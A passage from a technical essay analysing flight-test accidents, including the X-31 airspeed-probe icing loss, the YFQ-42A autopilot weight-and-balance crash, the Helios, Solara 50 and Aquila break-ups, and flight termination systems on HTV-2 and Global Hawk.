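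| Others in the control room | Most were unaware that the heater did not work | Some saw the mismatch but did not tell the whole room |
| Chase pilot, Dana Purifoy | Not recorded | Did not hear Lang's reading; noticed a problem only when the aircraft pitched up |

David Webber, a test conductor who was taking notes in the control room, sat between an engineer who knew that the heater did not work and the colleague the engineer had to convince. In slides attached to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2024), Webber describes the acting test conductor as relatively new to the aircraft. Several experienced people had left for the next project, and their replacements could learn only from the documents. Nobody had updated the flight manual or the return checklist to show that the heater did not work.

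Other X-31 pilots made the same mistake as Lang. Joyce says four of the five active pilots believed the heater worked, and according to Webber's slides, no pilot remembered its removal. The aircraft had made about 300 flights in the 20 months since the change. In dry air, pilots can't tell from the cockpit whether the heater is working, so none of those flights would have corrected the mistake.

Communications were also poor. Lang talked to the control room through an open microphone, and a system normally relayed his words to the chase aircraft, but the relay caused so much static that the team had switched it off for this flight. Purifoy therefore heard only what people said on the radio. Otherwise, he might have compared Lang's 207 knots with his own instruments. The control room had static too. Levine reports in *X-31's loss* that the chief engineer, John Bosworth, could not make out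 what Lang said about the heater. Bosworth later said he should have called for a pause so that everyone could state clearly what was happening.

Lang knew that the aircraft was flying in moist air and that its airspeed reading was wrong, and the systems engineer knew that the probe had no heat. Together, these facts would have identified the fault. When the engineer spoke up, some of his colleagues moved their headsets aside to discuss what he said, and this conversation was not on the intercom either.

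The airspeed should have been enough to raise suspicion. Rogers Smith, another X-31 pilot, said years later that anyone on the programme would know that a 20-degree angle of attack meant about 135 to 140 knots. In level flight the wing's lift has to equal the aircraft's weight, so each angle of attack corresponds to one speed. At 207 knots and the same angle, the wing would have produced lift of about 2.3 times the weight, and Lang would have felt pressed hard into his seat. Neither number was alarming on its own, so both would have been acceptable under a test card that limited speed and angle separately.

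### The backup mode nobody selected

The X-31's flight control system had three backup modes, R1, R2 and R3, for different sensor failures. R3, the mode for bad air data, stopped adjusting the gains to the measured speed and used one of two fixed sets, which could control the aircraft from 450 knots down to landing. Pilots had already landed in R3 without trouble after earlier faults. According to Merlin, in *Lessons of History*, Lang could have selected R3 at any time before the loss of control.

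The computers would propose R3 only if they detected a failure. Then a tone would sound and a guarded button would light up, and the pilot would lift the guard and press the button. The system checked for bad air data by comparing two air data computers, which supplied four flight control computers. But both air data computers took their pressure from the single Kiel probe, so both calculated the same wrong speed. The comparison did not reveal this shared error, as with the runway cameras in glare. A run-time assurance monitor that relied on the same probe would have had the same weakness.

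Without a lit button to prompt them, someone had to think of selecting R3. Webber notes that there was no published procedure for this and that pilots practised selecting the backup modes only when a test required it. By custom, the pilot and the control room made the decision together. That is sensible when a problem develops slowly and both sides understand it, but here each side had only part of the information.

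Lang also had a small standby airspeed indicator near his right knee, with its own pitot tube. Joyce thinks its reading was probably close to the true speed, but Lang never looked at it. The control room could have asked him to read it out, which would have taken a few seconds and might well have shown whether the main airspeed reading was wrong.

According to Webber's title, the team had two minutes to solve the problem. That is much longer than the takeover budgets of a few seconds in the previous section, but nobody in the room knew that the time was limited. Once the warning sounded, Lang had no time to diagnose anything.

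### The board's findings and the team's objections

NASA's mishap board found that ice had gradually built up in or around the probe, causing a pressure error that led the computers to select the wrong gains. It then asked why the programme had allowed one blocked tube to bring down the aircraft.

Its main criticism was that the analysts who assessed the hazards had assumed a loss of air data would be obvious, for example after a bird strike, and that the pilot would then choose a backup mode. They had not dealt adequately with a tube that slowly fills with ice and keeps producing believable numbers. They had also analyzed a heated probe, and nobody revised the analysis after the probe was changed. Aviation Week's *X-31 BOARD CITES SAFETY ANALYSES, BUT NOT ALL AGREE* reported that Rockwell performed the analyses, NASA repeated them, and both underestimated the effect of large errors.

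Simulations had clearly shown that a pitot failure could be catastrophic, and the board listed the failure to act on these results as a cause. Lang had seen this kind of loss of control in the simulator. The board also found that many test and safety engineers believed the computers could identify an abrupt change in air data. It searched the flight control code and found nothing that did so.

The board faulted the way changes to the aircraft were communicated. Engineers had discussed the missing heat at a briefing, but it was not on the slides, and crews and controllers were not notified through a temporary operating procedure. The board recommended a review of all such procedures, an audit of every cockpit switch and label, safety training for the team, and a new search for single failures that could destroy the aircraft.

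The test plan banned flight in cloud and precipitation but, Levine reports, had no separate rule against icing conditions. The crew could therefore stay out of cloud and still fly in air moist enough to ice the probe. Purifoy said afterward that he had seen condensation trailing from the X-31's wingtips for much of the flight.

Some members of the team thought the board had put too little emphasis on test discipline. They believed a 70-knot error combined with possible icing should have stopped the tests, regardless of the hazard analysis. They were right that the crew didn't need to understand the flight control code to recognise an impossible reading. But stopping the tests would not by itself have saved the aircraft. Lang had finished his test points and was already going home when he lost control, and the descent probably pushed the reading down. An abort would have helped only if the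 team had used the pause to check the standby indicator and select R3. The lack of a procedure for doing this therefore seems at least as important as the failure to stop.

In response, the team fitted the second X-31 with a heated Kiel probe, moved the standby airspeed display to where the pilot would see it, repaired the microphone relay and programmed the computers to propose a backup mode if a single sensor gave implausible data. Pilots could now select the backup modes without consulting anyone. The aircraft flew again on 13 April 1995 and performed at the Paris Air Show in June.

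### A crash after take-off: the YFQ-42A

Much less has been published about the second accident. General Atomics is developing the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet, for the US Air Force. It is meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. It first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026, at about 1 p.m., one crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, a spokesman said that nobody was hurt and that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended".

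General Atomics and the Air Force investigated the crash together. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" and describes the aircraft as a total loss. The centre of gravity is the point at which the aircraft would balance.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles basic flying, while separate mission software from other companies chooses manoeuvres. The mission software is the part usually called the AI pilot. No published account attributes the crash to the mission software or says that the autopilot used machine learning. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) describes the autopilot as a high-performance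 design developed for this prototype.

### How a wrong balance point produces wrong commands

What follows is a general explanation with invented numbers, not a reconstruction of the crash.

An autopilot can calculate the centre of gravity by multiplying each weight by its distance from the nose, adding the results and dividing by the total weight. Suppose an empty aircraft weighs 8,000 pounds and balances 20 feet from the nose, and it carries 2,000 pounds of fuel centred 21 feet from the nose. The true centre of gravity is

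*(8,000 × 20 + 2,000 × 21) ÷ 10,000 = 20.2 feet*

If the software has the fuel at 20 feet, it calculates the centre of gravity at 20.0 feet, which is 0.2 feet (2.4 inches) too far forward. With 10,000 pounds of weight acting 0.2 feet further back than expected, the nose tips up with a moment (turning force) of 2,000 foot-pounds. A tail 12 feet behind the centre of gravity has to supply about 167 pounds of extra force to hold the nose down, which the autopilot's calculations don't include.

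The aircraft also responds more strongly to pitch commands. A stable aircraft resists changes in pitch in proportion to the distance between its centre of gravity and the neutral point, a fixed point further back. If the neutral point is at 20.5 feet, the autopilot uses a distance of 0.5 feet when the real one is 0.3 feet. The same tail movement then changes the angle of attack about 1.7 times as much as the software calculates. A controller that bases its commands on a model of the aircraft will keep commanding too much, much as the X-31's computers did.

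An aircraft that is 10 per cent heavier than calculated needs about 5 per cent more speed to lift off at the same angle of attack. At the calculated speed, it needs a higher angle of attack, which brings the wing closer to a stall. Software may also use the weight to set limits on its own commands, and a wrong limit can block a correction the aircraft needs.

Autopilots compare the aircraft's actual motion with the motion they commanded, so they compensate for many small errors of this kind. A large error is especially dangerous at take-off. While the aircraft is on the runway, its wheels carry part of the weight and help to hold it level, which hides the error. The error takes full effect at lift-off, when the aircraft has little height for a recovery and is moving too slowly for the tail to produce much force.

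### The return to flight and what is still unpublished

The YFQ-42A flew again on 20 May 2026, 44 days after the crash, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). General Atomics says technical authorities endorsed changes to the software after a "stringent evaluation", but its announcement does not describe the changes or how they were tested.

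Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, said that the team "pushed the envelope, identified a risk, learned from the data". He regards the crash as support for taking risks in testing instead of in service. That is reasonable for an aircraft with nobody aboard. His wording is odd for this accident, however, because as far as the public account goes, the aircraft met no unusual condition. Its autopilot had wrong weight and balance data, which designers have always had to calculate for every aircraft.

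D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reports that a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay over the China Lake range in November 2026. The target existed only digitally, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. An aircraft's weight changes suddenly when it releases a missile, and its balance usually does too, so the flight is some evidence that the revised autopilot can cope with such a change. That evidence is limited, because there was only one release and the announcements discuss the weapon rather than the autopilot.

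The company and Air Force statements do not say how large the April error was, whether the calculated weight was too high or too low, or where the wrong value came from. They also leave out how high the aircraft climbed, how long it flew and what the ground crew saw on their screens.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have intervened. The aircraft takes off automatically at the push of a button, and on a test flight reported in February 2026 a person on the ground sent it commands for more than four hours, according to Excélsior's *GA-ASI alcanza un nuevo hito con un vuelo semiautónomo de CCA*. A person who sends commands to an autopilot has not taken over from it, and if those commands go through the same faulty calculation, they won't correct the error. The published accounts do not mention a backup mode like R3 or any attempt to use one. The remark about safeguards could refer to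 keeping people away from the flight path or to a deliberate flight termination, so it does not settle the question.

### Time and remedy

In both accidents, the control system used a wrong internal value that nobody could see by looking at the aircraft. A chase pilot can't see a gain setting, and an aircraft with the wrong balance point in its software looks no different on the runway. In the first section's terms, the error was part of *z*, the conditions that the team does not check.

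An independent check can expose such an error, as with the false altitude reading in the first section. The X-31 team had the standby indicator and the known relation between speed and angle of attack. For weight and balance, a ground crew can weigh the aircraft on scales under each wheel and compare the result with the autopilot's figures. During the take-off run, an aircraft that is 10 per cent heavier than the autopilot's figure accelerates about 9 per cent more slowly than expected for its thrust. General Atomics has not said which of these checks, if any, it made.

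The X-31's pilot and engineers had perhaps two minutes to respond and a working backup mode. For the YFQ-42A, the time available depends on when the wrong value first existed. If it was already in the software before take-off, the team could in principle have found it on the ground, without time pressure. If the autopilot produced it only in flight, an operator may have had a few seconds at low height, and a takeover would have been of little use if the backup controls depended on the same value.

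## Solar aircraft broken up by moving air: Helios, Solara 50 and Aquila

The X-31 and the YFQ-42A crashed after their computers used wrong values. Three solar-powered aircraft instead broke in flight because the air around them moved more than the aircraft or their controls could tolerate. NASA lost Helios in 2003, Google lost Solara 50 in 2015, and Facebook's Aquila broke a wing just before landing in 2016. All three were uncrewed, and nobody on the ground was hurt.

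None of the investigations describes machine learning. Helios and Aquila had conventional autopilots. A remote pilot was flying Solara 50 by instruments, and the published account mentions no autopilot action.

*Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap* (Noll, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs the Helios accident almost second by second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published only a short account of each of the Solara 50 and Aquila accidents, based largely on what the operators reported. The NTSB's *Docket Contents* (2016) lists a single document in the public file on Aquila, the operator's 11-page accident form.

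### Why gusts matter more to slow aircraft

The force of the air on a wing is proportional to the square of the airspeed, as long as the air density and the wing's angle to the airflow stay the same. If an aircraft flying at 25 knots meets a 5-knot gust head-on, its airspeed rises to 30 knots and the load becomes

*(30 ÷ 25)² = 1.44*

times what it was, an increase of 44 per cent. A vertical gust changes the angle of the airflow instead, and this effect is also larger at low speed.

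| Airspeed | Extra load, 5-knot head-on gust | Extra load, 8-knot head-on gust | Change in airflow angle, 5-knot updraught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 knots | 44% | 74% | 11 degrees |
| 100 knots | 10% | 17% | 3 degrees |
| 250 knots | 4% | 6.5% | 1 degree |

If a test plan assumes gusts of 5 knots and the real ones reach 8, the extra 3 knots add 30 percentage points to the load on the slowest aircraft and 2.5 points to the load on the fastest. If both aircraft's wings had a 50 per cent margin, only the slowest aircraft's wing would be in danger.

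Solar aircraft fly slowly because sunlight provides little power, so designers give them huge wings and very light structures. Helios had a 247-foot wingspan and weighed 2,320 pounds, or about 1.2 pounds per square foot of wing. A small private aeroplane weighs roughly ten times as much per square foot.

Once an aircraft is moving with the air, wind adds load only when it changes. A limit on wind speed in a test plan is therefore partly a substitute for a limit on turbulence, which is harder to measure.

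### Helios: a heavier aircraft on the same wing

Helios was a flying wing, with no fuselage or tail. AeroVironment built and operated it for NASA. In 2001 it reached 96,863 feet with its weight spread fairly evenly along the wing, so each part of the wing supported roughly its own weight. For a long-endurance flight in 2003, the team added a 520-pound fuel cell at the centre and a 165-pound hydrogen tank near each tip. The aircraft now weighed 735 pounds more. The team strengthened the spars (the main beams) in the tip sections, but Noll and colleagues say the wing as a whole was no stiffer.

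Helios's wing bent upwards in flight, and the amount of bend determined how stable the aircraft was. On the first flight with the fuel cell, the wingtips usually rose 11 to 17 feet. Analysts had predicted that the aircraft would become unstable in pitch if the tips rose more than about 30 feet.

One was the aircraft's pitch inertia. When the wing is nearly flat, almost all the weight lies close to the pitch axis, so it takes little force to raise or lower the nose. When the tips rise, the hydrogen tanks and outer wing move far above that axis and the fuel cell hangs below it. Over the range of bending on the accident flight, pitch inertia grew fivefold, so the same elevator force would change the pitch rate only a fifth as quickly.

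The other reason was that the centre of lift moved further above the centre of gravity. Any aircraft can swing slowly between diving and climbing. It speeds up in the dive, gains lift, climbs, slows down and dives again. Pilots call this motion a phugoid, and it usually dies out or grows slowly. When Helios's wing was strongly bent, the motion was more like that of a pendulum whose swings get larger.

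The analysts had not predicted that the wing would stay bent. When the tips rose, the autopilot raised the elevators (hinged surfaces along the trailing edge), which reduced lift at the centre of the wing. The tips kept their lift because the elevators on the outer 40 feet of each wing were fixed. The tips also twisted to a steeper angle as they rose, which gave them more lift. Both effects kept the wing bent after the gust had gone.

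### What the weather limits covered

Helios took off from Kauai in Hawaii, where mountains shelter a strip of calmer air to the west and the trade winds blow past on either side. The boundaries between the calmer air and the trade winds, called shear lines, are turbulent, and the crew tried to climb out between them. The 2003 aircraft flew faster than its predecessors but climbed no faster, so it stayed longer in the rough air at low altitude.

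The team's mission rules set a limit of 1.0 metre per second on small vertical air movements, measured at the airfield with a sound-based instrument. On 26 June 2003 the reading rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the highest the meteorologist had seen before a take-off, then fell to 0.7. He had already called the flight a "very marginal GO", because he expected turbulence from the southern shear line during the climb. The weather met every written limit, and the team launched the aircraft.

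The airfield instrument could not measure the air 10 miles offshore, where Helios broke up. To judge conditions there, the crew relied on an observer in a helicopter, who looked for whitecaps on the sea. Later simulations showed that the shear lines often lean north with height, so whitecaps don't reliably show where the turbulence is at 2,800 feet.

Even weak gusts could shift lift toward the wingtips. In one calculation by Noll and colleagues, air sinking at half a foot per second at the centre of the wing and rising at the same speed at the tips moved noticeably more lift to the outer wing of the 2003 aircraft than to that of its predecessor. They considered that exact pattern very unlikely. But it corresponds to a change in the air's vertical speed of about 0.008 feet per second for each foot along the wing, and in their weather simulations, changes of 0.01 or more occurred 2 to 3 per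 cent of the time in the northern shear line.

### Ninety-one seconds

| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | Takes off | |
| 10:22 and 10:24 | Tips rise about 30 feet; the nose swings gently; both episodes die out | Two ground crews are handing over control, and neither notices |
| 10:33:34 | | The pilot remarks that the wing strains have been negligible; an engineer replies that they are the biggest ever |
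| About 10:35 | Speed swings by 2 feet per second either way | The pilot sees on the wing-tip camera that the bend is high |
| 10:35:12 | Bend eases slightly, then grows past 30 feet | The pilot raises the commanded speed from 37 to 38 feet per second |
| 10:36:03 | Speed swings by 10 feet per second either way | The pilot asks how to stabilise the aircraft |
| 10:36:17 | Swings are almost off the scale | The pilot says he is in a big phugoid |
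| 10:36:23 | Pitches down sharply | The pilot switches off the automatic speed control |
| 10:36:28 | Leading edge of the right wing breaks | |

Noll and colleagues count 91 seconds from the crew's first attempt to understand the high bend to the start of the break-up. Most of that time was of little use because the swings roughly doubled with each cycle of eight or nine seconds. At that rate, a swing of 10 feet per second at 10:36:03 would reach 40 about 17 seconds later, exceeding the normal airspeed of 38. In the last dive the aircraft reached about two and a half times its maximum design speed, though the investigators don't give the figure in knots. Dynamic pressure rises with the square of airspeed, so it was then about six times what it would have been at the design limit.

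Investigators recreated the autopilot's elevator commands from the recorded data and found that it had worked exactly as programmed. However, when the wing was strongly bent, the autopilot's responses to pitch and airspeed largely cancelled each other out. Its commands also reached two built-in limits. This was the kind of hazard Canclini described, in which no part is broken.

The pilot's panel let him choose autopilot settings but not move the elevators directly, and it had no attitude display. The bend had moved the horizon out of the wing-tip camera's view, so he couldn't see the pitching until it was large. He then chose the emergency procedure for an aircraft stuck nose-up, not the one for a slow pitch oscillation. The investigators concluded that nothing he did after the swings began to grow would have saved the aircraft.

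Even the first remedy, flying faster to flatten the wing, was doubtful. According to calculations in one of the studies for the investigation, more speed would increase the bend in steady flight. The crew believed it would flatten the wing, and their corrections had worked in earlier episodes.

The best chance to act came earlier, at 10:22:59, more than 13 minutes before the break-up, when the engineer's screen showed a wing strain of 103 per cent. He didn't report it until the pilot brought up the subject. If the plan had told him to call out any reading above 100, the crew could have discussed turning back while the aircraft was still recovering by itself. An aerospace engineer in a photo helicopter also watched the accident but had no link to the crew's control frequency.

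### Solara 50: rising air and late instruments

Google's Titan Aerospace was testing Solara 50 near Otto, New Mexico, on 1 May 2015. A winch began to tow the aircraft at 11:02:43, and it hit the ground 4 minutes and 16 seconds later. Aviation Safety Network and *Aviation Accident Summary DCA15CA117* both reproduce the NTSB's account.

The remote pilot recognised straight after the tow that his instrument data was delayed, so he tried to reach a safe height where a second pilot, who could see the aircraft, could take over and land it. He reduced power twice to steady the aircraft for the handover. The aircraft then met strong thermals (columns of warm rising air), climbed, and exceeded its design airspeed "for an extended period of time". People on the ground could see the wing deform, but the data delay kept the pilot from seeing the problem immediately. The left outer wing failed at about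 520 feet.

The NTSB doesn't give a wind limit, a design airspeed or the time between the overspeed and the failure. It also doesn't explain how rising air made the aircraft fly too fast, but a general mechanism is well known. To stop a climb in a thermal, a pilot lowers the nose, and an aircraft with very little drag then gains speed quickly.

A hypothetical solar aircraft glides best at 25 knots, where it sinks at 1 knot with its motors idle. To hold its height in a weak thermal rising at 2 knots, it has to sink through the air at 2 knots. Under the standard drag formula, this requires flying at about 37 knots, which more than doubles the air pressure on the wing.

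Delayed instruments make this worse. If the airspeed rises by 2 knots every second and the display is three seconds late, it shows 25 knots when the aircraft is flying at 31, and the load is already 54 per cent higher than it would be at 25.

A takeover was possible in principle, since the second pilot could see the aircraft without delay. But the first pilot wanted to hand it over in steady flight, which was hard with his instruments, and nobody attempted the handover. A plan could have required an immediate handover once the instruments proved unreliable, although handing over an unsteady aircraft a few hundred feet up is also risky. The account doesn't record whether anyone who saw the wing bending told either pilot.

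### Aquila: two targets and one control

The full-scale Aquila, with a wingspan of more than 140 feet, first flew at Yuma, Arizona, on 28 June 2016. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives an intended test limit of 7 knots of wind at flight altitude and a normal airspeed of 24 knots, but no maximum airspeed.

At 07:04 the autopilot flew a practice landing high above the ground and correctly aborted it on command. The crew noticed at that point that the wind had exceeded 7 knots. At 07:37 they commanded the real landing. On the final approach, the aircraft measured winds of 12 to 18 knots.

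A gust then lifted the aircraft above the planned descent path. The autopilot lowered the nose to return to the path, and the airspeed rose to 28 knots, which increased air loads by 36 per cent. As the aircraft regained the path, the autopilot began to raise the elevons, the control surfaces along the trailing edge, which pushed the rear of the wing down. Because the wing met the air at a low angle, it produced little lift to oppose this force, and the right outer wing bent downwards and broke. This happened about five seconds after the gust, when the aircraft was 20 feet above the ground. It landed hard four seconds later.

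The motors were near idle, and the propellers were already producing as much drag as the autopilot could command. Pitch was therefore the only useful control the autopilot had for holding both the descent path and the airspeed. Facebook acknowledged that the autopilot gave too much priority to the path.

The path mattered because the landing site was only 500 feet long. If Aquila glided 20 feet forward for each foot of height it lost (an assumed figure), being 20 feet too high would have carried it 400 feet further.

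The crew could have told the autopilot to break off the landing, as it had in practice. Five seconds is longer than the two seconds that the FAA's autopilot tests allow on approach before recovery starts. But climbing away would probably have required raised elevons at high speed, the combination that broke the wing. The NTSB doesn't say whether the crew tried it or what they saw during those five seconds.

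The crew knew 39 minutes before the failure that the wind was beyond the test limit. Ending the test then would not have removed the danger, because the aircraft still had to land and could do so only by autoland. As with Helios, a decision to avoid the danger had to come earlier. Facebook says the flight lasted three times as long as planned. Aquila took off at 06:07, so a flight of the planned length, about 30 minutes, would have ended well before the crew noticed the stronger wind. For an aircraft like this, a wind limit needs a margin for how much the weather may worsen before landing, and extending the flight uses up part of that margin.

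### Three ways of failing to foresee the weather

A team may list a condition but underestimate it. A team may also know the condition well but misjudge its effect on an aircraft that has since changed. Even with an accurate forecast, the air may move in a way that the autopilot cannot correct.

Helios broke up in winds within the range of earlier flights from Kauai, but the aircraft had been modified. The analysts knew about the instability above 30 feet and considered it acceptable because they had not predicted that the wing would stay bent. The programme's test hazard analysis rated poor stability and control as "remote". NASA (2004) attributed the loss to the lack of available methods that could predict how much more sensitive to turbulence the modified aircraft had become.

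The first fuel-cell flight, on 7 June, could have exposed the error, but the air was exceptionally smooth. The flight provided good evidence about the wing's shape in calm conditions but gave false confidence about turbulence. An independent adviser had recommended adding the weight in steps, the usual build-up approach in flight testing, but the team declined because of time and money.

Aquila best fits the third description, because the NTSB's probable cause refers to gusts "beyond the capabilities of the autopilot" and a better forecast would not have given the aircraft more drag. But the weather was also underestimated to some extent, since a better forecast might have kept the aircraft on the ground and the crew kept flying beyond a limit they had set themselves.

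Solara 50 comes closest to a case where the hazard was listed but underestimated, but the evidence is thin. The NTSB says no weather indicators clearly showed significant thermals before the launch. This suggests thermals were a recognised concern at the site, but no published hazard list confirms it. The instrument delay was a separate failure, and without it the pilot might have noticed the extra speed in time.

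### Changes after the accidents

Noll and colleagues made 29 recommendations for aircraft like Helios. They called for methods that calculate how structure, airflow and controls interact over time, because existing methods had mostly treated them separately or in steady flight. They also recommended more gradual flight testing after large changes, a live display of wing bend, and a way for the crew to reduce that bend. One supporting study recommended avoiding handovers of control during the climb and setting written conditions that would prompt a discussion about returning to base. According to a NASA notice reproduced by Energy BC, a joint planning team would consider the findings in its plans for high-altitude uncrewed aircraft.

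The live display would probably help most, because someone could monitor the quantity that determines stability against a set limit. The crew would still need an effective remedy, since flying faster might not work.

The NTSB's account of Solara 50 reports no design changes. Aerossurance's *Facebook Aquila Drone Accident* cites a January 2017 report that Google's parent company had scrapped the project.

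Facebook planned to add a spoiler or airbrake to Aquila so that the autopilot could descend more steeply without speeding up. It also decided to give airspeed priority over the descent path, even if the aircraft then had to land less accurately or go around. Aquila flew again on 22 May 2017 with spoilers and landed after an hour and 46 minutes, according to Aerossurance. The accounts of this second flight don't mention a gust like the one that broke the first aircraft's wing. Facebook ended its aircraft programme in June 2018.

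## Ending the flight of an uncrewed aircraft: HTV-2 and Global Hawk

Helios, Solara 50 and Aquila all fell close to where they broke. A fast or high-flying aircraft can travel much further after something goes wrong, and if it has no crew, the test range may have to terminate the flight to protect people elsewhere.

In the United States, a range's safety office decides whether an aircraft needs flight termination equipment. If it does, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets the requirements for that equipment. Not every aircraft needs it. The council's advisory *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) accepts a flight that will stay over unpopulated ground, or one with an expected casualty rate below one per million flight hours. An aircraft that crashes once every 1,000 hours would meet the casualty limit only where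 1,000 crashes would be expected to hurt fewer than one person.

### From the decision to the ground

A termination by radio command goes roughly as follows.

1. Radar, or position data from the aircraft, shows the range safety officer where the aircraft is and how it is moving.
2. Software predicts where the aircraft or its debris would land if termination began now, and the officer compares this area with the places the range must protect.
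3. The officer decides, and range safety staff operate the console themselves.
4. A ground transmitter sends an "arm" command and then a "terminate" command. US ranges commonly use 421, 425 or 428 megahertz. The receiver on the aircraft ignores "terminate" unless "arm" came first.
5. The receiver triggers the termination action. This may shut down the engine, drive the control surfaces to a position in which the aircraft cannot glide, open a parachute or fire explosive charges.

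For aircraft, the council suggests that using control surfaces to end the flight may be better than using explosives. With either method, the action must be irreversible once it starts, and the wreck must not drift into a protected area even in the worst expected wind.

The officer has to act well before the aircraft reaches the boundary. Suppose an aircraft at 20,000 feet is heading for a town at 300 knots. Tracking takes 1 second, the officer takes 3 seconds, and the equipment takes 0.25 seconds, the longest delay that most ranges accept between command and action. In those 4.25 seconds the aircraft covers about 2,150 feet. It then travels another mile forward as it falls, and a 40-knot wind carries it 5,400 feet farther during the 80-second fall. The officer therefore has to start deciding while the aircraft is still about 2.4 miles from the edge of the town.

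### Reliability, independence and testing

The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. To show this by trials alone, a manufacturer would need 2,995 terminations without a failure. The council therefore accepts compliance with its design rules, tests of the components, and checks of the complete system before flight instead. Passive electrical parts, for instance, must work through temperature cycles from at least −34 °C to 71 °C.

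No single failure may disable the system, although the council makes exceptions for parts such as antennas. The system needs its own power, and a fault elsewhere in the aircraft must not stop it from working. The X-31's two air data computers, which took their pressure readings from one probe, would not have met a single-failure rule like this.

An aircraft with an onboard autopilot and a remote pilot may have only one independent termination path if the ordinary control link can also command termination. The independent path must have priority, so that a fault in the control link cannot block it. An aircraft that flies itself needs a dedicated termination link as one of its termination methods.

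### When the aircraft loses its link

Many uncrewed aircraft have a lost-link procedure, so losing contact with one is not in itself a reason to destroy it. If the control link is lost for longer than a set time, the autopilot flies a preset route, often to a holding point and then home. The operator can resume control if the link returns. Under the council's 2018 criteria, ranges should verify that these "fly home" routines keep the aircraft inside its assigned airspace and over unpopulated ground.

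The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001) defines "fail safe" both as a design feature that puts a failed system into a state that will not cause a mishap and as a circuit in a termination system that activates when power or the radio signal is lost. An engineer who asks for a fail-safe response to a lost link could therefore get either an aircraft that flies home or one that dives into the ground.

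The table below shows how an aircraft with separate control and termination links could respond. The last row is an option in the 2025 standard, and the other rows are illustrative.

| Control link | Termination link | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Working | The autopilot flies the preset route, and the range can still terminate the flight |
| Working | Lost | The operator brings the aircraft home, away from people |
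| Lost | Lost | The onboard circuit terminates the flight after a set delay |

An aircraft can follow a preset route only if its other systems still work. In August 2011, a controller lost all data links with an EQ-4B, a communications-relay version of the Global Hawk, over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* (2012) reports that radar showed the aircraft flying on until normal turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet into an uninhabited area. Investigators found no clear cause. Whatever cut the links may also have damaged something the aircraft needed to fly.

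### HTV-2: an exception the onboard logic detected

The Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2) was an unpowered glider that a rocket carried to the edge of space. On its first flight, in April 2010, DARPA wanted it to cross 7,700 kilometres of the Pacific at Mach 20. Nine minutes in, eight of the agency's telemetry assets lost the glider's signal, according to FlightGlobal. The accounts of the flight do not mention machine learning.

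SpaceWar's *DARPA Concludes Review Of Falcon HTV-2 Flight Anomaly* (2010) reports that an independent review board studied the data for six months and concluded that the glider had too little control authority for the angle of attack it was programmed to fly at that speed and altitude. The most probable cause was that the glider yawed more than predicted, which led to roll.

Slides from DARPA show that the yawing moment made the glider sideslip, which produced a rolling moment. The flaps moved in opposite directions to counter it, until the rolling moment from the sideslip and other disturbances exceeded what they could counter. In an invented example, the flaps can cancel the roll from up to 2 degrees of sideslip. At a predicted 1.5 degrees, they have a quarter of their strength in reserve. At 2.1 degrees, the rolling moment is 5 per cent more than they can cancel, and the glider begins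 to roll, slowly at first.

The board described a gradual loss of control. According to Defense Update's *Falcon is Healthy, Few Tweaks Will Suffice to Fly the Next Mission*, the HTV-2's roll kept diverging until its rate reached the threshold at which the autonomous flight system commanded termination.

The engineers had only limited data on the HTV-2's aerodynamics in these conditions. Comparing its speed, altitude and angle of attack with the flight plan might have shown nothing wrong, because the plan itself called for conditions in which the glider could not stay under control. A limit on roll rate was enough for the onboard logic to detect the problem without identifying the excessive yaw, because the yaw eventually affected the roll rate. The same approach would have helped little with the X-31, whose motion looked normal until seconds before the pilot lost control.

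For the second flight, engineers planned to move the centre of gravity, fly at a lower angle of attack and use the reaction control system (small thrusters). A DARPA official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *HTV-2 Flight Anomaly Explained* said the vehicle and its software needed no major changes.

That flight, on 11 August 2011, also ended early, but for a different reason. A DARPA release carried by SpaceRef states that a review board validated the aerodynamic design and found new information about how the glider's materials responded to heat. The team had expected the skin to wear away gradually, but Air & Space Forces Magazine (2012) reports that larger pieces than anticipated peeled off and the glider rolled abruptly.

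The Christian Science Monitor's *DARPA hypersonic glider skin peeled off, says Pentagon* reports that the first shock waves from the gaps in the skin were more than 100 times what the designers had allowed for. The glider returned to controlled flight, but later upsets grew until it could not recover. A termination limit triggered by the first upset would have ended the flight while it was still producing useful data.

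Inside Defense (2012) opens by saying that the glider most likely broke up and crashed, but then quotes DARPA's statement that the safety system used the aerodynamic controls to make "a controlled descent and splashdown into the ocean". If DARPA's description is right, the glider could still steer well enough to control its descent. In either case, the onboard system responded to two unforeseen problems with unrelated causes because both disturbed the glider's motion.

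### Global Hawk: a termination nobody intended

On 29 March 1999, an RQ-4A Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999) reports that it crashed about 20 minutes later, at roughly 10:14 a.m. It had been flying normally at 41,000 feet over the neighbouring China Lake range. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* reports that the termination system destroyed the aircraft after receiving a test signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

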